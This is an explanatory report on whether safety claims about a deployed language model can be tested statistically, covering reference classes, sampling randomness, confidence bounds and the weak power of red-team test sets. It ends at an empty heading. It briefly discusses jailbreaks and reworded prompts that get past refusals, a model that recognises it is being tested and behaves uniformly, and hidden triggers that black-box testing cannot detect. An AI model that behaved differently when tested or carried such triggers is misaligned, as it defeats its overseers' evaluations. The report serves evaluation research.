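# Whether safety claims about a single deployed model can be tested statistically

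## Why a single model poses a statistical problem

Companies that build large language models test each new model before release and publish statements about what it will not do. A developer might state that "this model will not give usable help with making a nerve agent." To support the statement, staff send the model many requests, and a judge (a person, a written rule or another model) decides whether any response is a failure, meaning that it gives the help the developer ruled out. Kaur noted in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that every major laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deployment, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main empirical basis for oversight.

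If the judge finds no failures, the developer would like to say that the statement is very probably true, or that the chance of harm is tiny. The meaning of either probability is not obvious, because the developer will release this model only once. Either somebody will get usable help from it or nobody will, and there is no record of earlier releases under the same conditions to show how often they end badly.

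In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The top-level claim has a target of 1 in 10,000 over three months. Among the open objections to their own draft, they list that the number has no derivation and that nobody has assessed how confident to be in it. If the figure is the probability of unacceptable harm during those three months, a derivation would be hard to supply, because the figure describes one company, one installation and one quarter, and nobody will observe ten thousand such quarters.

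### Responses, deployments and models

A probability is easiest to measure when something happens many times, and a deployed model can respond many times. An evaluator can send the same request a million times, or a million different requests, to one system, meaning a fixed version of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) together with its instructions, tools, filters and settings. Such repetition is unusual. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts and that doctors cannot undo a treatment to try it again on the same patient, whereas a language model can produce independent answers to one question. Each input, with its response and the verdict on it, is a trial. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a trial is a failure when the input comes from a stated population of inputs. Evaluators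 can estimate p by counting how many trials fail.

A deployment cannot be repeated under the same conditions. If a developer withdrew a model and released it again, users would already have learned from the first release. There are few comparable models, and they differ in size, training, safeguards and users. A newer model also often has abilities that the older ones lacked.

The claim about nerve agents usually concerns the whole deployment, while the data come from individual responses. Because a deployment consists of a great many responses, its probability of containing a failure can be far higher than that of any single response. Suppose users hold ten million conversations with a system on some dangerous subject, and each conversation has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of producing a failure. The probability of at least one failure in the deployment is then about 63%.

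That arithmetic holds only if the model fails in real use at the rate evaluators measured, and that rate depends on the population of inputs they chose. It also leaves out events that change the failure rate of all later responses together, such as a user discovering a trick that no evaluator tried and posting it online, or an engineer switching off a filter by mistake. An evaluator could not estimate how often such events happen, even from a billion responses sampled beforehand.

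### The reference class problem

One way to assign a probability to a single deployment is to use the frequency among similar cases, as insurers do, but the result depends on which cases are chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a man who wants to know his probability of living to 80. He is a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname. The share of people who reach 80 presumably differs among men, non-smokers and male non-smokers. He belongs to all of these groups, so he has several frequencies and no single probability. The set of cases whose frequency is used as the probability for a particular case is called the reference class, and the difficulty of choosing it is the reference class problem.

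Narrowing the class makes the remaining people more like him, but it also leaves fewer of them. We can drop the vowels, on the assumption that they have no bearing on survival, and add age, weight and medical history. If we kept adding traits until the class matched him in every respect, it would contain only him.

An evaluator of AI models reaches that point almost at once. A new model belongs to the class of all language models, the class of models from the same developer, and the class of models capable enough to help a trained chemist. For a safety claim about nerve agents, the last class is arguably the relevant one, but for a frontier model it may have very few members, none with a long history.

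Responses also belong to more than one reference class. A question about a toxic compound is a chemistry question, an English-language question, and perhaps an attempt to get around the safeguards, and the failure rate may differ for each class. For responses, though, evaluators can collect new data. If two evaluators disagree about how often a system fails on some kind of request, they can write more requests of that kind and count the failures.

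### What a probability could be in a single case

Philosophers disagree about what probabilities are, and the main accounts treat one-off events differently. Frequentists identify a probability with a relative frequency. On the simplest version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if someone tosses a coin exactly once, the probability of heads is either 0 or 1, whatever the coin's bias. A release that happens once would likewise have a probability of harm of 0 or 1, which nobody learns until it is over. This problem remains even if a deployment contains millions of responses, because a thousand tosses also make up a single trial of a thousand-toss experiment. Other frequentists define probability as the frequency in an imagined endless series. Richard von Mises, who held a view of this kind, accepted that the phrase "probability of death," when it refers to one person, "has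 no meaning at all for us."

Propensity theorists take a probability to be a physical tendency. Karl Popper attributed this tendency to the whole arrangement that produces an outcome, such as the set-up for throwing a die rather than the die alone. This view suits AI testing fairly well. Kaur argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because it also depends on the procedure for eliciting responses, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and changing any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same. Propensity theorists disagree about whether single events have probabilities. Some speak only of repeatable conditions and their tendency to produce stable frequencies, which gives probabilities to a model's responses but not to its single deployment. Others allow a tendency to produce a particular result on one occasion, but the philosopher Donald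 Gillies objects that no test could check a claim about such a tendency.

On the remaining account, a probability is a degree of belief, or credence. A classic analysis equates a person's credence in a claim with the price she regards as fair for a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If her fair price for a bet on the nerve-agent claim is 0.98, her credence is 98%. This account covers one-off events, since people can set such prices for an election or a football final. One argument for requiring credences to follow the rules of probability is that if her prices break the rules, a clever opponent can sell her a set of bets on which she loses whatever happens. But the rules allow very different credences in the same claim, so a developer with a credence of 0.98 and a critic with a credence of 0.2 can both be consistent.

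Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects other accounts of probability as well as frequentism, although philosophers often count it as an objection to frequentism alone. A propensity belongs to a type of set-up, and one event is an instance of many types. The release of a model, for example, may be a release of a chatbot, a release with a particular filter, and a release in a particular year. Credences face the same problem if evidence is supposed to constrain them. It seems reasonable that a person who knows how often something happens should match her credence to that frequency, but she has to choose the class in which to measure it. She can avoid the choice by holding any consistent credence she likes. Hájek calls accounts that avoid the problem in such ways "no-theory" theories, and objects that they leave it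 unclear why anybody should act on the resulting number.

Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. There is one probability of reaching 80 given that a person is a male non-smoker, and another given a fuller description, but there is no unconditional probability of reaching 80. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, though Hájek concedes that it leaves open which condition to use when deciding what to do. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, raises the same problem in medicine. Responding to a proposal that doctors should interpret probabilities for individual patients as credences, Devanesan argues that calling the number a credence does not settle which objective considerations ought to constrain it.

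Forecasters often give probabilities for one-off events, and some of them have good records. But those records give frequencies for the forecasters' judgments, not for the events themselves, and hardly anyone has a record on events as rare as a chatbot contributing to a chemical attack. Hájek's conditional reading seems more useful to a developer. An evaluator can estimate the probability of a failure given a fixed system and an input from a described population. The probability that the release will lead to harm has no definite value until someone specifies what it is conditional on, and for many of the relevant conditions no frequency will be available.

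### Where the randomness in a test comes from

A language model is a fixed computer program, but its answers depend partly on chance, and some of that chance is deliberate. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the software around it normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw is weighted toward the most probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding. *Robustness is Important* (2025), a study of language models as tools for fitting data, found that runs of the same prompt may differ slightly even at temperature 0, because tokens can tie for most probable and the software may break the tie at random.

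Sampling matters for safety because a request that the system refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compares one greedy response per request with 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1.0, using five openly available models with safety training and a public set of harmful requests. Only a small portion of the requests produced harmful output with greedy responses. Significantly more did with repeated sampling, and the ranking of the models by safety sometimes changed. The models are small and well behind the current frontier, so the rates may not carry over, but a single response per request can miss rare failures in any system that samples its answers. Query-level risk is the probability that one fixed input produces a failure under repeated sampling.

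The other source of chance is the choice of inputs, which remains even if the model always gives the same answer to the same question. Wang gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions. If a model would answer half of all the possible questions correctly, its score on a random hundred has a standard deviation of 5, because the score depends on which questions are drawn.

Wang separates the two sources with a standard identity, which takes a simple form for failures. Write q(x) for the query-level risk of input x, so that p is the average of q(x) over the population. The variance of a single trial's outcome is then

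p(1 − p) = Var[q(x)] + E[q(x)(1 − q(x))],

where E stands for the average over inputs. The term Var[q(x)] comes from the choice of inputs, and the other term comes from sampling the answers. Imagine a system that fails 1% of the time on every input, and another that always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. Both have a failure rate of 1%, and a test with one response to each randomly chosen input cannot tell them apart. For the people who rely on them they are very different. An attacker needs only patience with the former, and needs to find the right question for the latter.

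An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the result applies only to the questions in the test or to a wider population of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses statistical models to divide up the variance in test results. According to ExecutiveGov, it distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar ones. A safety claim is almost always about the broader population, since users will ask questions that were not in the test.

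### Independent trials

Most of the standard calculations assume that trials are independent, meaning that, for a given failure rate, the outcome of one trial does not change the probability of failure in another. Sending the same few inputs many times can badly violate this assumption. With the system that always fails on 1% of inputs, an evaluator who picks ten inputs at random and runs each a thousand times has 10,000 trials but only ten inputs, and will see no failures about 90% of the time. If the evaluator drew 10,000 inputs separately, a test without failures would be almost impossible.

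Less obvious dependence between trials causes similar problems. Fifty paraphrases of one question provide less evidence than fifty different questions, and a judge who misreads one kind of answer will misread it throughout. Kaur considers a model that infers it is being tested and adopts a single policy for the whole test, in which case more trials may add little information.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorems connecting probabilities to long-run frequencies rest on assumptions, such as independence, that nobody can know to be true and that anyone using the theorems must postulate. This is less of a problem in a test, because evaluators can draw inputs at random and start each conversation afresh, which makes independence a reasonable assumption, though not a certain one. They can't control inputs this way in deployment, where users copy each other's successful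 prompts.

### Confidence and credence

Evaluators commonly report a result "with 95% confidence." For an upper confidence bound, this means that over many repetitions of the whole test, the procedure used to calculate the bound gives a limit below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. Readers commonly mistake the percentage for the probability that the reported result is true. How strongly a person believes a particular claim, given everything she knows, is called her credence.

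A procedure can have 95% confidence even when one of its results doesn't justify being 95% sure. For example, an evaluator could ignore the model and roll a twenty-sided die. If she rolls a 1, she announces that the failure rate is at most 0, and otherwise she announces that it is at most 100%. The second claim is always true and she makes it 95% of the time, so the procedure has 95% confidence. Yet when she rolls a 1, nobody should be 95% sure that the model never fails. Sensible procedures use the data and do much better, but their guarantee is also about how often the procedure is right, not about any single result.

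Confidence therefore also depends on repetition, here of the test on the same system, which is possible at least in principle. Credence needs no repetition, so a person can assign one directly to the claim that this deployment will not help anyone make a nerve agent. But the test results alone do not determine that credence. The person must start with a prior credence and revise it in light of the results, using Bayes' rule, so the developer and the critic may read the same clean test and still disagree.

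## Stating a safety claim so that a test could refute it

The developer and the critic may also disagree because they have different claims in mind. "This model will not give usable help with making a nerve agent" might mean that ordinary users will almost never get such help, or that even a determined chemist never will. If the model answered a thousand ordinary chemistry questions without giving such help, that would be some evidence for the first claim but very little for the second.

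Developers often publish vaguer claims than this. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a document describing new models and their tests), Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low." That may fairly summarize the company's judgment, but it gives no rate, population or period, so it is hard to know what observation would refute it.

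In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) collected 56 safety claims about self-harm, violence and bias from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They judged that outsiders could check 29 of them by sending prompts and reading the responses. Of the other 27, 18 concerned behaviour inside the model or an evaluation that outsiders cannot repeat, 6 concerned a single component or configuration in isolation, and 3 were claims that no prompt could settle. Even a checkable claim can be hard to refute. One is that "models will, without extensive jailbreaks, occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts" (a jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards). A harmful answer is consistent with this claim, and a run of refusals is only weak evidence against it, because "occasionally" could mean one time in ten or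 one in a million.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims, such as a score on a benchmark, from normative ones, such as that a model is safe enough to release. A test can refute a descriptive claim directly, but it bears on a normative claim only after someone has decided how much failure is acceptable. The paper calls for authors to submit an inventory of their safety claims, with each claim's scope, the materials needed to check it, and the sources of uncertainty.

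### Seven choices

To make the nerve-agent claim testable, the developer must specify the system, the harm, what counts as one trial, the target population, the judge's criterion, the tolerated rate and the period.

A safety claim needs to describe the system precisely because the same weights behave differently in different products. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the model receives standing safety instructions, than through the API without them. Sampling settings can also affect behavior. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one prompt many times at a temperature of 0.7 and saw no harmful responses, but saw four at a temperature of 1.0.

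A safety claim can be unclear about which model it covers. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers some requests that Claude Fable 5 declines. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis included these fallback answers in Fable 5's scores, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Anyone making a safety claim about Fable 5 must similarly decide whether a harmful answer from Opus 4.8 counts against that claim.

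The developer then has to describe the harm, because "usable help" might or might not include facts from a textbook. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included requests such as tips for using adult dating apps. A model that answers those requests will score badly, even though its answers don't violate the usage policies the test is based on under any reasonable reading.

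A trial may be a single response, a conversation or a determined user's repeated attempts, and the choice greatly affects the measured failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an input with a 1% chance of producing a failure has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts. They also sampled 50 responses to each of 160 prompts from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and found at least one failure for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study of the same model, with one response per prompt, had reported 31%, though part of the gap may come from a higher temperature and a different judge.

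Published figures sometimes mix units, such as prompts and responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Testers had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. Readers can work out the share of prompts that produced such a response (about 1.2%) but not the share of responses that were more harmful, which is closer to what users encounter. Kaur also argues that when an expert sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, they count as a single trial.

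The developer could define the target population as all users, people who ask about the subject, or people who attack the safeguards. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of the prompts in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is a failure rate only for those prompts. Most customers presumably never send a jailbreak, and real attackers may use prompts that are easier or harder to refuse than the company's.

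The judge's criterion determines which responses count as failures, and for rare harms small errors in applying it can swamp the result. Suppose a judge flags a share t of the true failures and a share f of the harmless responses. As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the measured failure rate will on average be

t·p + f·(1 − p).

If the true rate p is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, the measured rate will be about one in a thousand.

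Moshood and colleagues ran into this problem. They made 1,836 reworded versions of harmful prompts and sent them to both models. Three automatic judges, voting by majority, flagged 312 cases as ones where a model refused the original prompt but complied with a reworded one. Human reviewers confirmed only 19. In 159 cases the rewording had removed the harmful intent, and in many others the model had not complied. The reviewers looked only at flagged cases, so the automatic judges may also have missed some failures.

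The tolerated failure rate is a value judgment, which no test can determine. The period the claim covers matters because a system with a fixed failure rate produces more failures the longer it runs. Developers also change instructions and filters, and the old test results then no longer describe the system in use.

With all seven choices made, the claim might read: "During 2027, this version of the model, with its current instructions, filters and settings, will give usable help with making a nerve agent in at most one in a million of the conversations in which users ask about nerve agents. Help counts as usable if at least two of three chemists following a written rubric judge it usable."

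### Four forms of claim

The claim about nerve agents now states a limit on an average. A developer could instead make a claim about the riskiest input, the whole deployment, or every possible input. In the table, p is the failure rate and q(x) is the query-level risk of input x.

| Claim | Precise meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Low average rate | p is at most a stated limit | More failures in random trials from the target population than the limit makes plausible |
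| No high-risk input | q(x) is at most a stated limit for every input x | One input that fails too often under repeated sampling |
| No failure during the deployment | No response that users receive is a failure | One failure in use |
| No failure on any possible input | q(x) = 0 for every x | One failure on any input |

A single failure does not necessarily refute a claim about the average failure rate. If the claimed limit is one failure in a million, one failure in ten million random trials is consistent with it. Two failures in a thousand trials would have only about one chance in two million if the claim were true, so they would refute it for practical purposes. But the trials must come from the target population, so a failure that an expert found after a week of searching is weak evidence about how common failures are.

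The right way to test the claim that no input is high-risk is to search for one that is. Suppose the limit is 1% and an evaluator finds a prompt that fails in 10 of 100 samples. If the true risk were 1%, a prompt would fail that often in fewer than one in a million tests. If she chose the prompt because it looked worst among thousands, she should test it again with new samples, since some prompts look bad by luck.

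A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can avoid sampling error. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses to a fixed prompt and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. The total is a lower bound on the prompt's true query-level risk, because the search may miss some harmful responses. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a related method that computes guaranteed bounds, to a chosen tolerance, for models whose weights are public. Both methods deal with one prompt at a time, so they can refute a claim about all inputs but can confirm it only for the prompts tested.

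A system may have no high-risk input and still fail in deployment, because small risks add up. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define aggregate risk as the probability of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one response:

1 − (1 − q(x₁))(1 − q(x₂)) … (1 − q(xₙ)).

Before release, nobody can refute the claim that the deployment will contain no failures, but a test can make it very implausible. If a test finds that relevant requests fail at a rate of one in ten thousand, and the developer expects a million of them, about a hundred failures should follow. The claim that there is only a 99% chance of no failure is harder to refute, because even a failure during deployment would be consistent with the remaining 1%.

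One confirmed failure refutes the claim about every possible input. Taken literally, this claim is almost certainly false for a model that samples its responses. The model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so every response has some chance of appearing, including instructions for making a nerve agent. The risk could be zero only if something else in the system, such as a filter or a rule that discards improbable tokens, blocked all such instructions.

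Of the claims they studied, Moshood and colleagues had suitable prompts for nine that a harmful answer could contradict. They report confirmed counterexamples to six and record the other three as "no counterexample observed" rather than verified. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

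At least one of the six counterexamples is debatable. Moshood and colleagues count a response that listed ethnic slurs as a counterexample to the claim that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs." That claim came from a passage about a benchmark for bias in question answering, so Anthropic could reply that it described only answers on the benchmark. Naming a target population in the card would have prevented this dispute.

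### One tolerance with two denominators

Suppose a system receives 10 billion requests a year, of which 1 million concern the harm, and only those 1 million can lead to a failure. If the developer tolerates at most one expected failure a year, the failure rate can be no higher than one in a million for relevant requests, or one in 10 billion for all requests.

These limits allow the same number of failures but lead to different tests. An evaluator who samples only relevant requests learns something from every trial. If she samples from all traffic, where only one request in 10,000 is relevant, a million trials include about a hundred that could have failed.

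Testing relevant requests is therefore much more efficient, but the evaluator has to know what such requests look like, including those that users disguise as harmless, and how many to expect. If 10 million arrive in a year instead of 1 million, a system that exactly meets the limit per relevant request will produce ten expected failures instead of one.

The denominator also affects how safe a system sounds. Suppose a system receives 10 billion requests a year, of which 1 million are relevant, and gives harmful help in response to every relevant one. Its developer could truthfully announce that it handles 99.99% of requests safely. If the system instead failed on one relevant request in a hundred, it would produce 10,000 failures a year, which is 10,000 times the tolerated number. Its failure rate across all requests would be one in a million, the same figure that would be acceptable across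 relevant requests alone. A reader can therefore learn very little from "one in a million" without knowing the denominator.

The same risk can also be stated per user. If a thousand people each send a thousand relevant requests, one expected failure a year is a risk of about one in a thousand per person, which sounds much more alarming than one in 10 billion.

Allowing one expected failure is also a weaker standard than allowing none, because it leaves a 63% chance of at least one failure, as in the earlier example of ten million conversations. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would need a limit of about one failure in 100 million relevant requests.

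### What a finite test can certify

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, proved results about which of these claims testing can support. They define a task as a distribution over items, such as prompts, and a judge that scores each response. A capability is any quantity that depends only on how the model's scores are distributed on each task in a family, such as its average error on every task or the largest of those averages. An evaluation protocol is a rule for choosing finitely many items, possibly based on earlier results, and producing an estimate of the capability. It succeeds if, for every model in the class under study, the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The tests are black-box, so the evaluator sees responses or scores but not the model's internals.

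The results for averages are mostly encouraging. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the failure rate to within ε under each of m known distributions of requests, such as those from students, professional chemists and hobbyists. Testing each distribution separately takes on the order of m/ε² trials, up to a logarithmic factor, and for some families of distributions no protocol does substantially better. But if the distributions overlap, the evaluator can use one sample for all of them. She draws inputs from a single distribution S, then estimates the failure rate under each distribution D by weighting the verdict on each input x by D(x)/S(x), so that inputs more common under D than under S count for more.

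The cost depends on how large these weights become. Wu and colleagues measure the mismatch between D and S by

χ²(D‖S) = Σ S(x)·(D(x)/S(x) − 1)²,

where the sum runs over all inputs x. For a given S, the worst mismatch is the largest value among the m distributions. The χ²-radius, V, is the worst mismatch under the best possible choice of S. A number of trials on the order of

(1 + V)·log(m/δ)/ε²

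is enough to estimate all m averages at once.

If the distributions are identical, V is 0. If they have no inputs in common, 1 + V equals m, and sharing the sample saves nothing. In one construction from Wu and colleagues, each distribution is spread evenly over a different half of the same set of inputs. Sampling evenly from the whole set then gives weights of 0 or 2, so 1 + V is at most 2 however many distributions there are. They also prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable for protocols that meet a certain overlap condition, but leave the general case open.

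This result needs no assumptions about how the model works, which is a great advantage with language models. But it assumes that the evaluator knows the distributions, and developers rarely know in advance what users will send. The accuracy ε is an absolute error, so checking a limit of one in a million requires an ε smaller than one in a million, which makes 1/ε² more than a trillion. Methods designed for rare failures need far fewer trials.

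For correctness on every case, the main result is negative. Here Wu and colleagues represent the model by a small logical circuit that takes n binary digits as its input and outputs 1 when it fails. The evaluator wants to estimate the number of failing inputs to within M. They prove that if the number of queries T satisfies

T·(2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²,

then, for large enough n, no black-box protocol can succeed with probability at least 2/3 for every such circuit.

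The proof compares a circuit that never fails with one that fails only on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, placed at random. The chance that any query falls in the block is at most one in four. If none does, the evaluator sees no failures from either circuit, and no single estimate can be within M of both true failure counts, 0 and 2M + 1. The failing circuit can be very simple, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers. So knowing that a model is small would not rule out errors on untested inputs.

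An input of 40 binary digits has about 1.1 trillion possible values. If a block of 101 of them caused failures, 2.7 billion queries would probably miss it. If users chose inputs evenly at random, the system would fail about once in 11 billion requests. It would meet a limit of one failure per 10 billion requests on average, even though the claim that it never fails would be false.

Language models are not circuits of this kind, and Wu and colleagues say only that they expect similar results for neural networks. The theorem shows that clean black-box tests can't rule out errors concentrated in this way, but it doesn't show that real models have them. The possibility matters if someone has planted a hidden trigger or if attackers are searching for the inputs that cause the errors.

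Extra knowledge about the model can change the result. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s among certain chosen digits is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests will expose a wrong one. To certify a language model this way, someone would have to show that any failure would affect a large share of inputs. That seems very difficult when people can address the model in any words they like.

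### Staying consistent with many reference classes

A critic can dispute even a well-stated average by asking about a narrower class of requests, such as those in Tamil or those late in long conversations. Multicalibration, a method from research on algorithmic fairness, keeps predictions consistent with many reference classes at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses it for models that make predictions about individuals, such as whether a patient will return to hospital.

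Let f(e) be the predicted probability for case e, and let F(e) be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The predictions are ε-consistent with a class C if

|E[f(e) | e in C] − E[F(e) | e in C]| ≤ ε,

which means that the average prediction in the class is within ε of the actual frequency. They are multicalibrated for a collection of classes if they are ε-consistent with every class in it. The classes may overlap.

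A statistician looks for a class in which the average prediction is off by more than ε, corrects the predictions there, and repeats this until no such class remains. Each correction reduces the mean squared error by an amount that depends on ε and the size of the class. Since the error cannot fall below zero, the process must end.

The same idea helps when two predictors fit all the classes anyone has checked but often disagree substantially. The cases where the first predictor gives a much higher probability than the second form one new class, and the cases where it gives a much lower one form another. At least one of these classes must be fairly large, and the predictors can't both be right on average within it, so the statistician can use it to correct at least one of them. Roth and Tolbert conclude that the reference class problem becomes less serious when people make many predictions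 and have the data to check them, although it remains for any single prediction.

An evaluator could use this method to predict how likely each request is to produce a failure, with test verdicts as the outcomes, but rare failures require much more data. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 data points would bring two reasonably good predictors within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases. That tolerance is too large for a rare harm, because a predictor that always answers zero is within 0.05 of the actual frequency in every class where failures are rarer than 5%. In their bound, the amount of data grows as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the tolerance, so making ε ten times smaller requires about 3,000 times as much data.

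Test verdicts are also the wrong outcomes to use if the claim concerns harm in the world rather than the model's responses. A hospital can correct its predictions using records of which patients came back. For a new harm, such as a chemical attack carried out with a chatbot's help, there may be no recorded cases in any class, so a developer could not correct its predictions this way.

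## What a run of tests without failures shows

Suppose an evaluator draws n conversations independently from the target population and the judge finds no failures. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate p may not be. The probability that all n trials come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is much smaller than 1/n, a clean run is very likely, so it can't rule out rates that small. The usual upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

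(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A clean run would be even less likely at any higher failure rate. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Clean trials | 3/n | Exact 95% bound | Exact 99% bound |
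|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.994% | 1.52% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% | 0.153% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0000999% | 0.000154% |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. With fewer patients, the exact formula gives a noticeably different bound. For example, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false admissions among 20 components. The exact bound on the rate of false admissions is 13.9%, whereas 3/n would give 15%.

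Some bounds are slightly higher because they come from two-sided intervals, which divide the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. Nazeri and colleagues use such an interval, and its upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3.7/n after a run without failures.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so 300 trials of a system that never fails still give a bound of 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, describes how regulators have companies use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that patients report only after a drug goes on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. The review also applies the rule to subgroups, where n is the size of the subgroup. If 60 of an evaluator's 3,000 trials without failures were in Tamil, the bound for Tamil would be about 5%.

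The nerve-agent claim allows at most one failure in a million relevant conversations, so an evaluator would need about 3 million trials without a failure to support it. Under the claim, three chemists must also judge the responses. If each chemist spent one minute on each conversation, they would spend 150,000 hours in total.

### When some trials fail

The same reasoning works if the judge finds failures. For k failures in n trials, the upper Clopper-Pearson bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

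Σ C(n, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. With k = 0 this reduces to the formula for a clean run.

With no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. One failure raises it to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. Even if such a bound is acceptable, a developer may well refuse to release a system with a known way of producing nerve-agent instructions. For the four flagged prompts out of 328 in the Claude 2 model card, Kaur calculates a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The upper limit is more than twice the observed share of 1.2%.

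### Testing against a limit

An evaluator can use a one-sided test to check a developer's claim that the failure rate p is below a limit p₀. The null hypothesis, which the evidence has to overturn, is that p is at or above p₀. The evaluator accepts the claim only if a system with a failure rate of exactly p₀ would have that few failures at most 5% of the time. This is equivalent to requiring the 95% upper confidence bound on p to be below p₀.

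With p ≥ p₀ as the null hypothesis, a developer who runs too few trials can't establish the safety claim. If the null hypothesis were instead that the system is safe, a developer could pass by running very few trials. The minimum number of trials without a failure needed to reject p ≥ p₀ is 299 for a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about 3 million for one in a million.

A test's power is the probability that it will support the claim when the claim is true. Below the minimum number of trials, the power is zero, because even a run without failures leaves the upper bound on the failure rate above the limit. For example, if the limit is one in a million, a system exactly at the limit would complete 300 trials without failures 99.97% of the time, and a system with a thousand times the permitted failure rate would do so 74% of the time. A run of 300 trials without failures is therefore likely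 even for many systems that are far too dangerous.

Even with enough trials, a system that meets the limit can fail the test by bad luck. The table shows the chance of passing for a limit of 0.1%.

| Trials | Failures allowed | True rate 0.05% | True rate 0.01% | True rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 22% | 74% | 97% |
| 4,742 | 1 | 31% | 92% | 99.9% |
| about 19,400 | 12 | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

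In the first row, the system may well have no failures, but it cannot pass because the bound would still be about 1%. If a system's true failure rate is half the limit, the developer needs more than six times the minimum number of trials to have a reasonable chance of showing that it meets the limit. Developers whose systems have failure rates far below the limit can use shorter tests.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves, counting a trial as a success if the model shows the dangerous capability (a failure in this report's terms). They applied the tests and curves to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent had too little power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy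 claims. Those evaluations could not support the conclusion people drew from them, though the models may still have lacked the capabilities.

Kaur calculated how often a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would complete well-known sets of test prompts without a failure. It would do so 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 59% of the time on AdvBench, which has 520. None of the eight sets Kaur examined has the 2,995 prompts needed to set an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. Seven are large enough for a limit of 1%, so they can still support claims about fairly common failures. These calculations treat the prompts as independent draws from the target population, which gives too much credit to sets that researchers wrote or selected by hand.

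Showing that a new model is safer than the old one is harder than showing that its failure rate is below a limit. Kaur calculates that AdvBench has only a 23% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

### Deciding when to stop

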